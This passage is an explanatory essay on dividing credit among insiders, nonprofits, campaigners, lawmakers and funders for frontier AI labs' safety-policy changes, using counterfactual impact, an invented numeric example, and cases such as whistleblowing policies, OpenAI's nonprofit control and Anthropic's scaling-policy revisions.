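# Dividing credit when several organizations claim the same change in a frontier AI lab's policy

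## Why one lab decision has several claimants

Dividing credit for a policy change means working out how much of the change each contributor brought about. The question often comes up around frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because so many outsiders try to influence what they do about safety. Suppose a lab starts letting independent experts test its models before release. Some of its own employees probably argued for this. A research nonprofit may have worked out how to run the tests, a campaign group may have spent a year demanding them, and a foundation may have paid salaries at both. Any of these parties can make a credit claim, a statement that it helped bring about the result. Donors use such claims when they decide whom to fund. If three organizations each report the whole benefit as their own, a donor who adds up their reports will count it three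 times.

### What counts as a lab, and as a change of policy

There is no official list of frontier labs, but California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, comes close to defining them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide, *California's SB 53*, a "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also has annual revenue above $500 million, and has heavier duties under the law. When people talk about frontier labs, they usually mean Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

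The most visible kind of policy change is a published commitment. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, tracks these commitments. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025. Meta's policy, for example, commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the policy's critical risk threshold if the company cannot mitigate the risk. These policies change often. METR's online index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the September 2023 original to version 3.4. Each revision can have its own causes, so it makes little sense to ask who deserves credit for "Anthropic's policy" without specifying the version and clause.

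A lab can also change what it does without publishing anything, for instance by adding a test before each release, or it can publish a policy and then not fully follow it. The frameworks describe measures that developers intend to implement, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources warns in its summary of that update, *Second key update* (2025), that implementation can be mixed. Governance decisions are different because they determine who inside the company may approve or stop something. Under OpenAI's published framework, for example, an internal advisory group reviews and approves the company's threat models, which are accounts of how a model could cause severe harm.

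Two organizations can therefore both speak of a lab's "policy on testing" and mean different events. For example, a campaign group may have won a public promise to run tests that employees had already been running for a year. The group and the employees both achieved something, and they aren't competing for the same credit. Dividing credit becomes difficult when the parties mean the same change.

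### Who contributes

A lab's policy changes only when people inside the lab act. Executives make the final decision, and staff write the drafts, build the procedures and argue for the change in meetings that no outsider attends. Their contribution is probably the largest in many cases and the hardest to document.

Research nonprofits supply ideas and technical work. METR says it introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023. It has also written example frameworks and offers to advise labs preparing their own. Campaigners try to change the lab's incentives through petitions, protests, open letters or support for legislation. Journalists can also affect those incentives by reporting a practice that the company would rather not defend in public.

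Lawmakers can require a change, or make it look likely that they soon will. Many people and organizations may contribute to a single rule, as SB 53 shows. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts to propose something better. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), names three outside organizations as the bill's sponsors: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. It also lists as supporters a coalition of civil society, labor and AI safety groups, along with Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates.

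The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A previous draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that provision to meet objections. The final text largely lets each lab decide how much outside testing to do. If a Californian lab now invites more outside testers, lawmakers may have influenced the decision, but they did not require it. Governments can also get results without legislating. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, according to METR.

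Funders are one step further removed from a lab's decision. Founders Pledge, which directs philanthropic money, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help regulators test frontier models and to make the institutions that use the results more durable. If a lab changes its conduct because a regulator has become better at testing, the regulator, the grantee and the grantmaker each have some claim to have helped.

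Most of this evidence shows only that an organization took part in an effort, for example by sponsoring a bill or making a grant. It does not show that the organization has claimed credit for what a lab later did, let alone that the lab would have acted differently without it.

### What people want credit for

People ask who deserves credit for quite different purposes, and a way of counting that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

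Sometimes the purpose of assigning credit is praise. *Taking Credit* (2019), a philosophy article, imagines two brothers whose cake wins a £500 prize. The brothers would not each demand £500, but the article argues that people who claim credit for team accomplishments often forget that it has to be shared and take more than they deserve. The comparison works well for money but less clearly for praise, because thanking the employees who pushed for outside testing leaves no less gratitude for the campaigners. If everyone gets a little too much praise, the main harm is a less accurate account of who did what.

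Rewarding work after the fact requires a stricter division of credit, because somebody pays for it. The best-developed scheme is the certificate of impact, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. The EA Forum's *Certificate of impact* describes how a person or organization completes work that benefits the world and then sells a certificate for it. The buyer may then claim credit for the impact, and the seller must acknowledge having sold it. Supporters like the scheme because it pays for results rather than effort. It also makes organizations address how much of the credit each can sell. If three organizations brought about one change at a lab and each sells a certificate for all of it, the buyers together pay three times for the same impact.

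A funder deciding where to give next needs to know what difference the new money would make, which is a separate question from who deserves credit for a past change. An organization that was indispensable last year may have no good use for another million dollars, and the only group able to do the next job may be one whose work last year turned out to be unnecessary. Past credit matters to this decision only as evidence of what an organization is likely to achieve.

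Rewarding past work is easily confused with funding future work. In 2021 Noora Health, a charity that trains the mothers of newborns in South Asia, auctioned a digital token, and the winning bid was worth $5.23 million at the time. The token resembled a certificate of impact, but according to the EA Forum entry the bidders were paying for the prospect of future work, which makes the purchase closer to an ordinary donation than to a reward.

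### The 500% problem

Funders who compare organizations usually rely on two quantities. Counterfactual impact is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without the contributor. Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* (2019) writes it as a formula, in which "World without agent" means the world as it would have gone in the agent's absence:

Counterfactual impact (agent) = Value (World) − Value (World without agent)

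Cost-effectiveness is impact divided by cost, for example in units of value per million dollars.

Both definitions are harmless for an organization that works alone, but they cause trouble when several organizations contribute to the same change. Joey Savoie's post *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018) describes this problem in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Savoie, who worked at the charity Charity Science, observed that an action often plausibly requires five different people or organizations. If any one of them had been absent, the action would have failed. If each therefore takes 100% of the credit, the movement as a whole claims 500% for one action.

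Savoie compared this to an episode at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, drawn from the book *Epic Measures*. Separate groups there used their own methods and assumptions to estimate deaths from different diseases. A staff member added up the figures for malaria, diarrhea, tuberculosis and measles in one poor country and found that they exceeded the country's total deaths.

In both cases, nobody was checking the sum, and each group had a reason to prefer a high number. But if every death is assigned to one cause, a total above 100% proves that at least one estimate is wrong, whereas if a decision needed all five organizations, each can truthfully say it was indispensable. This difference makes the problem of credit puzzling. Savoie therefore thought the problem would arise even among people who were as honest and careful as they could be.

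Asking organizations for a more modest percentage doesn't help much either. In a comment under Savoie's post, an evaluator from Founders Pledge recalled asking policy groups how much credit they should take for a particular change. They gave answers like 40%, and the evaluator could not tell what such a figure meant. Asking when the change would have happened without the group worked better, although the evaluator admitted that this was a very difficult question. A group that only brings a reform forward by a year has achieved less than a group whose work was necessary for the reform to happen at all, and a percentage alone doesn't show which of these happened.

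### An example with numbers

A small invented case lets us compare ways of counting credit. Suppose a frontier lab adopts outside testing, which means that independent experts examine the model for dangerous capabilities before each major release and the lab waits for their findings. The practice is worth 40 units a year and lasts three years, so it is worth 120 units in all. A unit stands for whatever the funder cares about, such as a given reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. The figures are fictional and don't estimate what outside testing is worth at a real company.

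Three parties work for the change.

| Party | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Insider team | Designs the procedure and wins over the lab's executives | $1.5 million |
| Research nonprofit A | Develops the tests and shows that outsiders can run them | $2 million |
| Campaign group B | Makes it costly for the lab to refuse | $0.5 million |

This example leaves out journalists and lawmakers and includes funders only as a source of money. Real cases are more complicated, and adding or removing a party can change the result of a credit calculation, but three parties are enough to produce the main difficulties.

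The example has two versions with the same parties, costs and outcome. They differ only in what would have happened if one of the parties had stayed out.

Version 1 is a case of joint necessity, meaning that the change would fail if any one of the three contributors were missing. Without the insiders nobody could get the procedure through the company, without A there would be no credible tests to adopt, and without B the executives would see no reason to hurry.

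In version 2, the insiders need less help because they can put together adequate tests themselves. They only need an outside reason for the executives to agree, and either A's demonstration or B's pressure would be enough. A contributor is redundant if the result would have happened without it because the others were enough, so each outside group is redundant as long as the other takes part. The insiders remain indispensable because A and B cannot change the lab's procedures from outside.

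The value of each possible combination completes the set-up:

| Who takes part | Value in version 1 | Value in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders, A and B | 120 | 120 |
| Insiders and A | 0 | 120 |
| Insiders and B | 0 | 120 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Any one party alone, or nobody | 0 | 0 |

An observer who saw only the outcome could not tell the two versions apart, because in both, all three parties worked on the campaign and spent their money, and the lab adopted outside testing. The versions differ only in the table's rows for situations that never happened, and for a real lab an evaluator has to guess those rows.

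Finally, a funder with $2 million could pay for either nonprofit A or Project R, but not both, because each costs $2 million. Project R has nothing to do with the lab. A single organization runs it from start to finish, and it yields 100 units of value.

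## What credit claims assert, tested on documented lab changes

After the lab in the example adopts outside testing, nonprofit A and campaign group B could each write in an annual report that they "helped bring outside testing to a frontier lab". Both statements would be true, but A would mean that it built the tests, and B would mean that it made it harder for the lab to refuse. So before dividing credit, we need to know what each organization claims it did.

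### Five kinds of claim

Credit claims about a lab's policy mostly come down to five statements, which organizations often mix.

| Claim | What would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| We had the idea | An earlier proposal that resembles the policy | Whether the lab would have thought of it anyway |
| We pressed for it | Letters, protests, lawsuits or meetings before the decision | Whether the pressure affected anyone who decided |
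| We advised on the text | Comments sent while the lab was still drafting | Which passages would have been different without the advice |
| We paid for the work | A grant, and a record of what the grantee did with it | Whether the grantee would have found the money elsewhere |
| We made the decision | A vote or a signature | How much choice the decision-makers had |

All five claims can be true of one change. A might have been the first to propose outside testing and later commented on the insiders' draft, while B ran its campaign, a foundation paid A's salaries, and the lab's executives signed the procedure. Because they did different things, each can describe its own part without denying what the others did.

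None of the five statements includes the claim that the lab would have acted differently without the claimant, which is the usual test of whether the claimant made a difference, but readers tend to assume it. If B writes "we campaigned for outside testing, and the lab has now adopted it", B has reported two facts, and most people will take the first as the cause of the second. In version 2 both facts are true, but the lab would have adopted testing without B because A's demonstration was enough.

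Claims start to conflict when they become exclusive, meaning that an organization says its own work made the difference and implies that another's made none. Suppose A reports that its tests convinced executives who were ignoring the protests, and B reports that the protests forced a change from executives who never looked at the tests. At least one of them is wrong. If A had said only that the tests made the change possible, and B that the protests made it urgent, both could be right, as in version 1.

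### Whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy explains how staff can report wrongdoing or danger, who will investigate, and how the company will protect whoever reports it. Between October 2024 and January 2026, two frontier labs published such policies, and one of the two rewrote its policy. Insiders, journalists, campaigners and lawmakers were all active on the subject during or shortly before that period.

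The sequence begins in May 2024, when, according to the technology news outlet The Information, OpenAI got into trouble over a little-noticed rule that departing employees had to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a December 2025 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that in July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such disclosures. In October it became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy, which was three pages long.

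The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, began its "Publish Your Policies" campaign on 30 July 2025, nine months later. Its press release, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), lists more than 30 backers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Transparency International. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that had not published their policies, and says that OpenAI published after the revelations about its non-disparagement clauses. AIWI therefore claims no credit for OpenAI's publication, which happened before the campaign began.

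The insiders who complained probably have the best claim to OpenAI's first publication of its whistleblowing policy, but their claim doesn't fit the table well. They objected to exit agreements and to limits on talking to regulators. If their complaints led the company to publish the policy, they caused a change they may never have asked for. There is also some evidence of earlier activity inside the company, since OpenAI (2026) says in *OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy* that it opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, a month before the dispute. It gives its belief in rigorous debate about AI as the reason for having a policy, and mentions neither the dispute nor any campaign.

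#### Anthropic publishes

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. That December, Anthropic published its rules for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the policy partial because Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under policies it had not yet made public. The reporting channel already existed, since Anthropic had earlier given METR some information about how staff used it, but outsiders could not read the rules until December.

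AIWI had pressed for this, lobbying both publicly and privately, according to Transformer. AIWI's article mentions the campaign and its 35 or more signatories as context but does not say that the campaign worked. It praises Anthropic as the first company to publish its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, made a similar remark to Transformer before the policy came out.

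That praise slightly understates the law's possible role. SB 53 was less than three months old, and AIWI's later summary of its requirements includes anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation. The summary doesn't mention a duty to publish the whole policy, so Koch may well be right that no regulator was pushing for publication. But when a company has to check its reporting rules against a new statute, it has an obvious occasion to publish them. Transformer also notes that Anthropic openly supported the bill, which makes it harder to tell whether lawmakers influenced Anthropic or Anthropic was already inclined that way.

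Comparing companies helps somewhat. AIWI's campaign addressed five companies that had not published their policies, and one of them, Anthropic, did so within five months. In December, four of the six companies that AIWI tracks were still keeping their policies private. If campaigning had been enough on its own, more of them should have published, so something particular to Anthropic must have mattered too. The campaign may still have been necessary, because Anthropic may have been willing but slow, and a request from respected experts can get such a task done. It would help to know whether anyone at Anthropic had proposed publication before July 2025.

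According to Koch, one company, which he would not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. The letter is good evidence that the company noticed the campaign, but no evidence that any company changed its policy because of it.

#### OpenAI's revision

Before OpenAI announced its revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026, AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version with outside specialists, sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company. This is the "we advised on the text" claim. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical.

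OpenAI's improvements are fairly concrete. It gave its compliance team a central role, which partly answers AIWI's worry that the legal department had too much control over reports. It made AI safety concerns a separate category with its own review path. It also promised to acknowledge a report within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases.

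AIWI disclosed near the top of the same article, and again further down, that according to OpenAI the revision was already under way when the findings arrived. Without this disclosure, most readers would have taken "8 of 13" as a measure of AIWI's influence.

The figure measures how closely the new text matches the advice. To estimate AIWI's influence, one would have to subtract the recommendations that OpenAI's draft already met before anyone at the company read AIWI's findings. If the draft already met six, AIWI can have affected at most two. If it met none, AIWI may have affected all eight, although other influences could still explain some of them. The published result would be 8 of 13 in both cases. A dated internal OpenAI draft would resolve much of this uncertainty.

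A good deal of overlap would be likely even without AIWI. Its reviewers worked from well-known standards, including Transparency International's principles and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which also applies to OpenAI. A company lawyer who started from the same documents would probably make many of the same changes. The new policy cites SB 53 and links to the California attorney general's page for whistleblowers, so OpenAI clearly considered the law. Rivalry may also have influenced OpenAI. The Information described it in a headline as one-upping Anthropic, which had published its policy only weeks before.

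On the other hand, a company that is already rewriting a policy may be unusually open to advice, because adding a clause to an open draft takes little effort. OpenAI's statement about timing therefore doesn't show that AIWI's work had no effect. AIWI still found no clear legal force behind the promise not to retaliate, no right of appeal, and no clear independence from the legal department and executives. Such provisions would probably restrict the company more than those it adopted. Their absence doesn't show whether AIWI influenced the policy, because a company could leave them out whether it took whatever outside advice was easy to accept or never read the advice at all.

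In their published accounts, AIWI and OpenAI don't contradict each other, because AIWI doesn't say that its assessment caused the revision and OpenAI doesn't say that the assessment changed nothing.

### OpenAI's nonprofit control

Many more parties pressed OpenAI over its corporate structure, and this time the company said publicly what had influenced it. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it announced a restructuring that would have ended that control, but on 5 May 2025 it said the nonprofit would stay in charge. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders.

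Opponents had spent months trying to stop the original plan. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company for betraying its charitable purpose. Encode (2024), the youth-led advocacy group that later co-sponsored SB 53, filed a brief in that lawsuit on 29 December 2024 asking the court to block the conversion. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general on 9 April 2025. The coalition Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware on 17 April. Former employees also opposed the plan in court and petitioned both attorneys general, who have authority over the charity.

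Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff in a letter that the reversal came "after hearing from civic leaders" and after discussions with the offices of the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025, *Evolving OpenAI's structure*). Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, gave the same account and thanked both offices.

Ten days later OpenAI answered the April petition in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, titled *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). OpenAI again credited consultation with civic leaders and engagement with the two offices. It also accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" and said their legal positions echoed those of its competitors. But it also called them "civic and nonprofit leaders", so it is hard to tell whether they are among the civic leaders the board says it listened to.

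Even if the board listened only to the attorneys general, the petitioners may have had an effect, because they had asked these officials to use their powers. If the petitions made the officials examine the plan more closely, the petitioners influenced OpenAI through them, and crediting the officials doesn't reduce the credit due to the petitioners. If the officials would have pressed just as hard anyway, the petitions added little. O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, report both the official scrutiny and the petitions without saying that one led to the other. The California attorney general's office told them only that it was reviewing the plan and still talking with OpenAI.

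OpenAI's explanation is valuable evidence because a board knows its own reasons better than anyone else does. But the company still needed the attorneys general to accept its new plan and was fighting Musk in court, so it had reason to credit the officials rather than Musk. Only the week before the reversal, a federal judge had let some of Musk's claims go forward to trial. That may have worried the board, but we wouldn't expect it to say so.

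Musk didn't claim any credit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Says OpenAI Reform Proposal 'Changes Nothing'* (2025) reports that his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the decision "changes nothing" and called it a dodge. Refusing credit is no better as evidence than claiming it, because saying that the lawsuit had worked would have weakened the case for continuing it. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That outcome is also weak evidence, because the lawsuit could still have affected the board in 2025, when it was facing trial.

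The other opponents were cautious about what they had won. Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general later in May that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but lacked detail. Encode's brief shows only that Encode took part before the decision.

Credit also depends on what the decision is compared with. OpenAI described it as continuity, since the nonprofit already controlled the company and would go on doing so. Control did not change from early 2025, so anyone claiming credit has to compare the decision with the December plan, which would have changed control substantially. They also have to show that OpenAI would have carried out that plan. Even then, the opponents only partly stopped it, since the company still went ahead with removing its cap on profits.

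### A safety report that came before the protest

Dates can rule out a claim that pressure caused a policy change, though they are rarely enough to prove it. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published one in April. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, protested the delay after the report came out, and a group of lawmakers complained in an open letter in August. Neither can have caused Google to publish in April.

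They may still have influenced what Google did later. A campaigner who says "we made Google take its reporting promises more seriously" is claiming a different result, which could be tested by comparing how soon and how fully Google reported on its next models with how it had reported before. People who complained in the weeks between the release and the April report at least did so early enough to have influenced its publication. A summary such as "Google published its safety report following criticism" could easily credit the loudest critics, who in this case spoke too late to have prompted the report.

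### Frontier safety policies

The early contributions to frontier safety policies are easier to trace because the people involved thanked each other in writing. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals, now METR, for originating a framework that "inspired our approach" and said ARC Evals' expertise had been instrumental when Anthropic designed its evaluation procedures. Anthropic therefore credits METR with the idea and with advice on part of the content, while Anthropic's own board formally approved the policy.

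METR passed some of this credit on in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which came out a week later. It named Paul Christiano as the source of much of the intellectual content and design, thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language, and acknowledged many others who had worked on similar ideas. Karnofsky gave a compatible account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), recalling that he worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch the basic idea". Pitching is a form of pressing, so this claim covers two rows of the table.

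The claim to have paid for the work is harder to trace. METR thanks a long list of donors on its website, including The Audacious Project and Schmidt Sciences. The list doesn't show which of them paid for the 2023 work, and being thanked by a grantee doesn't mean a donor has claimed credit.

METR currently describes its role modestly, saying that it "prototyped an approach" and that many developers have since adopted policies "built on this idea". This is a claim about where the idea came from. METR doesn't say that the companies would otherwise have had no policies, or that it persuaded any particular one of them.

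Anthropic has made a stronger claim for its own example. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy "did encourage" other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, and pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. It added that the principles behind such voluntary standards, its own included, had helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The researchers Williams and Freund lend this some support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, where they count eleven companies that followed Anthropic and say that many modeled their frameworks on its policy.

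Later policies borrowed the form of Anthropic's, which is good evidence that it influenced how they look, but weaker evidence that the other companies would have had no policy without it. When Anthropic published its policy, METR was already consulting several parties and hoped that more than one developer would adopt such a policy within months. OpenAI could have got the idea directly from METR. Governments were also promoting such policies, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomes the British government's advocacy of the approach. The promise that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, rather than Anthropic's example, could explain any policy that appeared afterwards.

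Advisers also have a claim to credit. GovAI, a research organization, says in its annual report for 2025 that it received a growing number of requests for expert input, including from AI companies writing their safety policies. A single late adopter could therefore owe the idea to METR, the model text to Anthropic, the deadline to the governments at Seoul and some of the wording to GovAI, so all of them could claim credit without contradicting one another.

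### When a lab weakens a commitment

The early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to stop scaling up its models, or delay their release, if they became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic once called this commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". On 24 February 2026 it released version 3.0, which drops the commitment.

In its place, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding. It turned several stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. The company gave three reasons: its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. An executive also told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors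 were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Whether people should keep the credit they took in 2023 for Anthropic's pause commitment depends partly on how firm the commitment was. Anyone who claimed credit for a guaranteed pause was claiming a firmer commitment than Anthropic had made. Williams and Freund point out that the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second version widened this exception to cover competitors who were about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy, says that it easily gave the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

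The revision doesn't undo some of the effects the policy had already had. Karnofsky believes Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without something very much like the policy. The company activated these safeguards in May 2025, and version 3.0 keeps them. If Karnofsky is right, whoever helped bring about the original policy can still claim credit for this improvement. Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

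The pause itself is different because most of its value lay in the future. If the lab in the running example abandoned outside testing after the first year, the world would have gained 40 units instead of 120. A's statement that it developed the tests and B's statement that it campaigned for them would still be true. But any organization that had reported a share of 120 units when the lab adopted testing would have to correct its figures, and organizations rarely correct old annual reports.

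The people responsible for withdrawing the commitment may not be the ones who brought about its adoption. METR didn't revise Anthropic's policy, but Karnofsky takes "significant responsibility" for the change, and so had a part in both creating the commitment and removing it. If the commitment failed because of its design, the original designers arguably share responsibility for its loss. Karnofsky accepts a version of this argument, and says that a less ambitious first design would have been better if it had been clear how hard the policy would be to revise.

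People who agree on who caused the change can still disagree about whether it was a loss. Karnofsky thinks the old requirements were distorting the company's assessment of its own risks, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have had such serious consequences. On that view, dropping them was an improvement, and having helped to introduce them is worth less than it seemed. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive, though they still worry about the lost pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its word. A credit calculation based on one of these judgments will not persuade someone who holds another.

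Anthropic takes credit for encouraging other labs to adopt safety policies. Williams and Freund fear that some of those labs will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happens, anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of these policies should, by the same reasoning, hold it partly responsible for their decline. The legal duties are harder to reverse, because a company cannot drop SB 53's duty to publish a framework by revising its own policy. It can still weaken much of what the framework contains.

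An organization can protect itself against some of this by reporting results as they arrive. In the example, it would claim partial credit for 40 units at the end of each year in which the lab carried out the tests, rather than for 120 units when the lab announced them.

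## Counterfactual impact and why separate claims do not add up

An organization that reports its results year by year still has to decide how much of each year's 40 units to claim. The most common answer is its counterfactual impact. For nonprofit A in the running example, this means:

Impact (A) = Value (insiders, A and B) − Value (insiders and B)

The first term is 120 units in both versions of the example, because the lab adopts outside testing in both. The second term is harder to estimate because nobody has observed the world it describes.

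### The world without the contributor

An estimate of what would have happened without A must include how the other parties would have reacted, so it is a mistake to remove A's work and leave everything else as it was. The insiders might have hired a consultancy to write the tests. Campaign group B might have given up on a lab that had no tests to adopt and campaigned about something else. Other donors' reactions also matter, since A's work may attract their money (leverage) or replace it (funging).

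These reactions can change the answer a great deal. If the insiders would have bought equally good tests elsewhere, the world without A is also worth 120 units, so A's impact is zero even though the lab uses A's tests before every release. If B, seeing no hope at the lab, would instead have spent its $0.5 million on another campaign worth 10 units, the world without A is worth 10 units and A's impact is 110. The running example leaves such alternatives out. Each value in its table is what the remaining parties would achieve after adjusting to the absence of the others.

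Philosophers who study causation have worked out in some detail which reactions belong in the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains the rule David Lewis used in the best-known theory of this kind. We keep the past as it was until just before the event we want to remove, and then let things take their course. Without this rule, someone could argue that A would have stayed out only if nobody cared about testing, in which case B would have stayed out too and the insiders would never have begun. That argument credits A with a general interest in testing that A did not create.

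An evaluator also has to specify what "without A" means. It could mean that A never existed, which is the right comparison for judging everything A has achieved, or that A existed but worked on something else. A funder who wants to know what one grant achieved should compare what happened with a case where only the grant is missing, since A might have done the work anyway.

### Three claims of 120 units

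The table below applies the formula to the running example. Each figure is the value the world would have lost without the party or parties in that row.

| Who is missing | Value lost in version 1 | Value lost in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | 120 | 120 |
| A only | 120 | 0 |
| B only | 120 | 0 |
| A and B | 120 | 120 |
| All three | 120 | 120 |

In version 1 (joint necessity), the insiders, A, and B can each truthfully report an impact of 120 units. Their reports add up to 360, which is three times the group's impact of 120 shown in the table's last row.

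### The dispute over adding

Joey Savoie warned in a post that five indispensable organizations could together claim 500% of the credit. Within three days, a critic replied under the post that the separate figures were correct and the mistake was adding them.

The critic's example has two parties. Darren gives $1 million to effective charities over his life. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to such charities, recruits him and, for the sake of the example, nobody else. Neither would have achieved anything without the other. The argument that something has gone wrong with counterfactual impact then has four premises:

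1. A contributor's impact is the difference between the actual world and a world in which that contributor alone is missing and everyone else reacts.
2. Without Darren, Giving What We Can moves no money, so Darren's impact is $1 million.
3. Without Giving What We Can, Darren gives nothing to effective charities, so its impact is also $1 million.
4. The impact of the two together is the sum of their separate impacts.

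It follows that the two together had an impact of $2 million, although the charities received only $1 million. Since that is absurd, at least one premise must be false. People who want to replace counterfactual impact with another measure reject the first premise, but the critic rejected the fourth.

The critic's reason was that each figure comes from a different comparison. To find Darren's impact, we imagine Giving What We Can carrying on without him, and to find the organization's impact, we imagine Darren carrying on without it. To find their joint impact, we imagine that neither exists, which gives the correct figure of $1 million. Adding the first two figures would require an impossible world in which Darren doesn't exist and also behaves as he would have without Giving What We Can.

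The critic's logic is right, and the arithmetic in version 1 shows the same thing. Adding the three impacts counts the actual 120 units three times and subtracts the value of three different hypothetical worlds, which is zero in each case. There is no reason to expect the total to equal what the group achieved.

Adding contributions works when they don't depend on each other. In the running example, the funder's other option, Project R, yields 100 units and has nothing to do with the lab. If both A and Project R had been missing, the world would have lost 220 units, 120 from A and 100 from Project R. Much of what donors add up is probably like this, such as the children two charities vaccinate in different countries. Adding is a reasonable habit, but it gives the wrong total when the organizations work on the same thing.

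#### What Savoie got right

However, funders do add these figures, which worried Savoie. Savoie's post describes a person who hears about effective giving from one organization, signs the pledges of two more, and then donates $1,000 through GiveWell, which recommends charities. Each of the four organizations may have spent $500 to win this donor. Each reports raising two dollars for every dollar spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

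If all four organizations were necessary, each of these reports is correct about its organization's counterfactual impact. A donor who relies on the reports to fund all four will still lose half the money, and checking them one at a time won't reveal the problem because each is correct on its own.

Another commenter thought that Savoie's real subject was coordination and gave an example of two donors, Anna and Bob, who have $600 each. They could both give directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, or they could each fund a different organization that promotes effective giving. A third donor, Casey, will give the foundation $1,000 only if both organizations are funded, because Casey needs Anna's to introduce the idea and Bob's to make it convincing.

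Suppose Anna knows that Bob will fund his organization. If she funds hers, Casey gives the foundation $1,000, but if she gives her $600 directly to the foundation, it gets only that. Her counterfactual impact is therefore higher if she funds the organization, and Bob can reason the same way. Together they raise $1,000 for the foundation, when they could have given it $1,200 themselves. The original critic called this a fair comment, acknowledged probably misreading Savoie's emphasis, and fully agreed about coordination.

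By the end of the exchange, the two sides were close to agreement, and both positions are correct. The critic had defended each figure as an account of what one party changed. Savoie had objected to a movement, or a donor with a large portfolio, treating those figures as parts of a total.

#### How often the totals are too high

They still disagreed about how much this matters in practice. A commenter from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, thought that two organizations are rarely both fully necessary, because if one had not existed, a similar one would probably have appeared, and the people involved would have found other useful work.

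We can use Version 1 to check how far the second of these reasons helps. Suppose that if the lab project fell through, each remaining party would do something else worth *x* units. Without A, the insiders and B would then produce 2*x* units, so A's impact is 120 − 2*x*. The insiders and B each have the same impact as A, so the three impacts add up to 360 − 6*x*.

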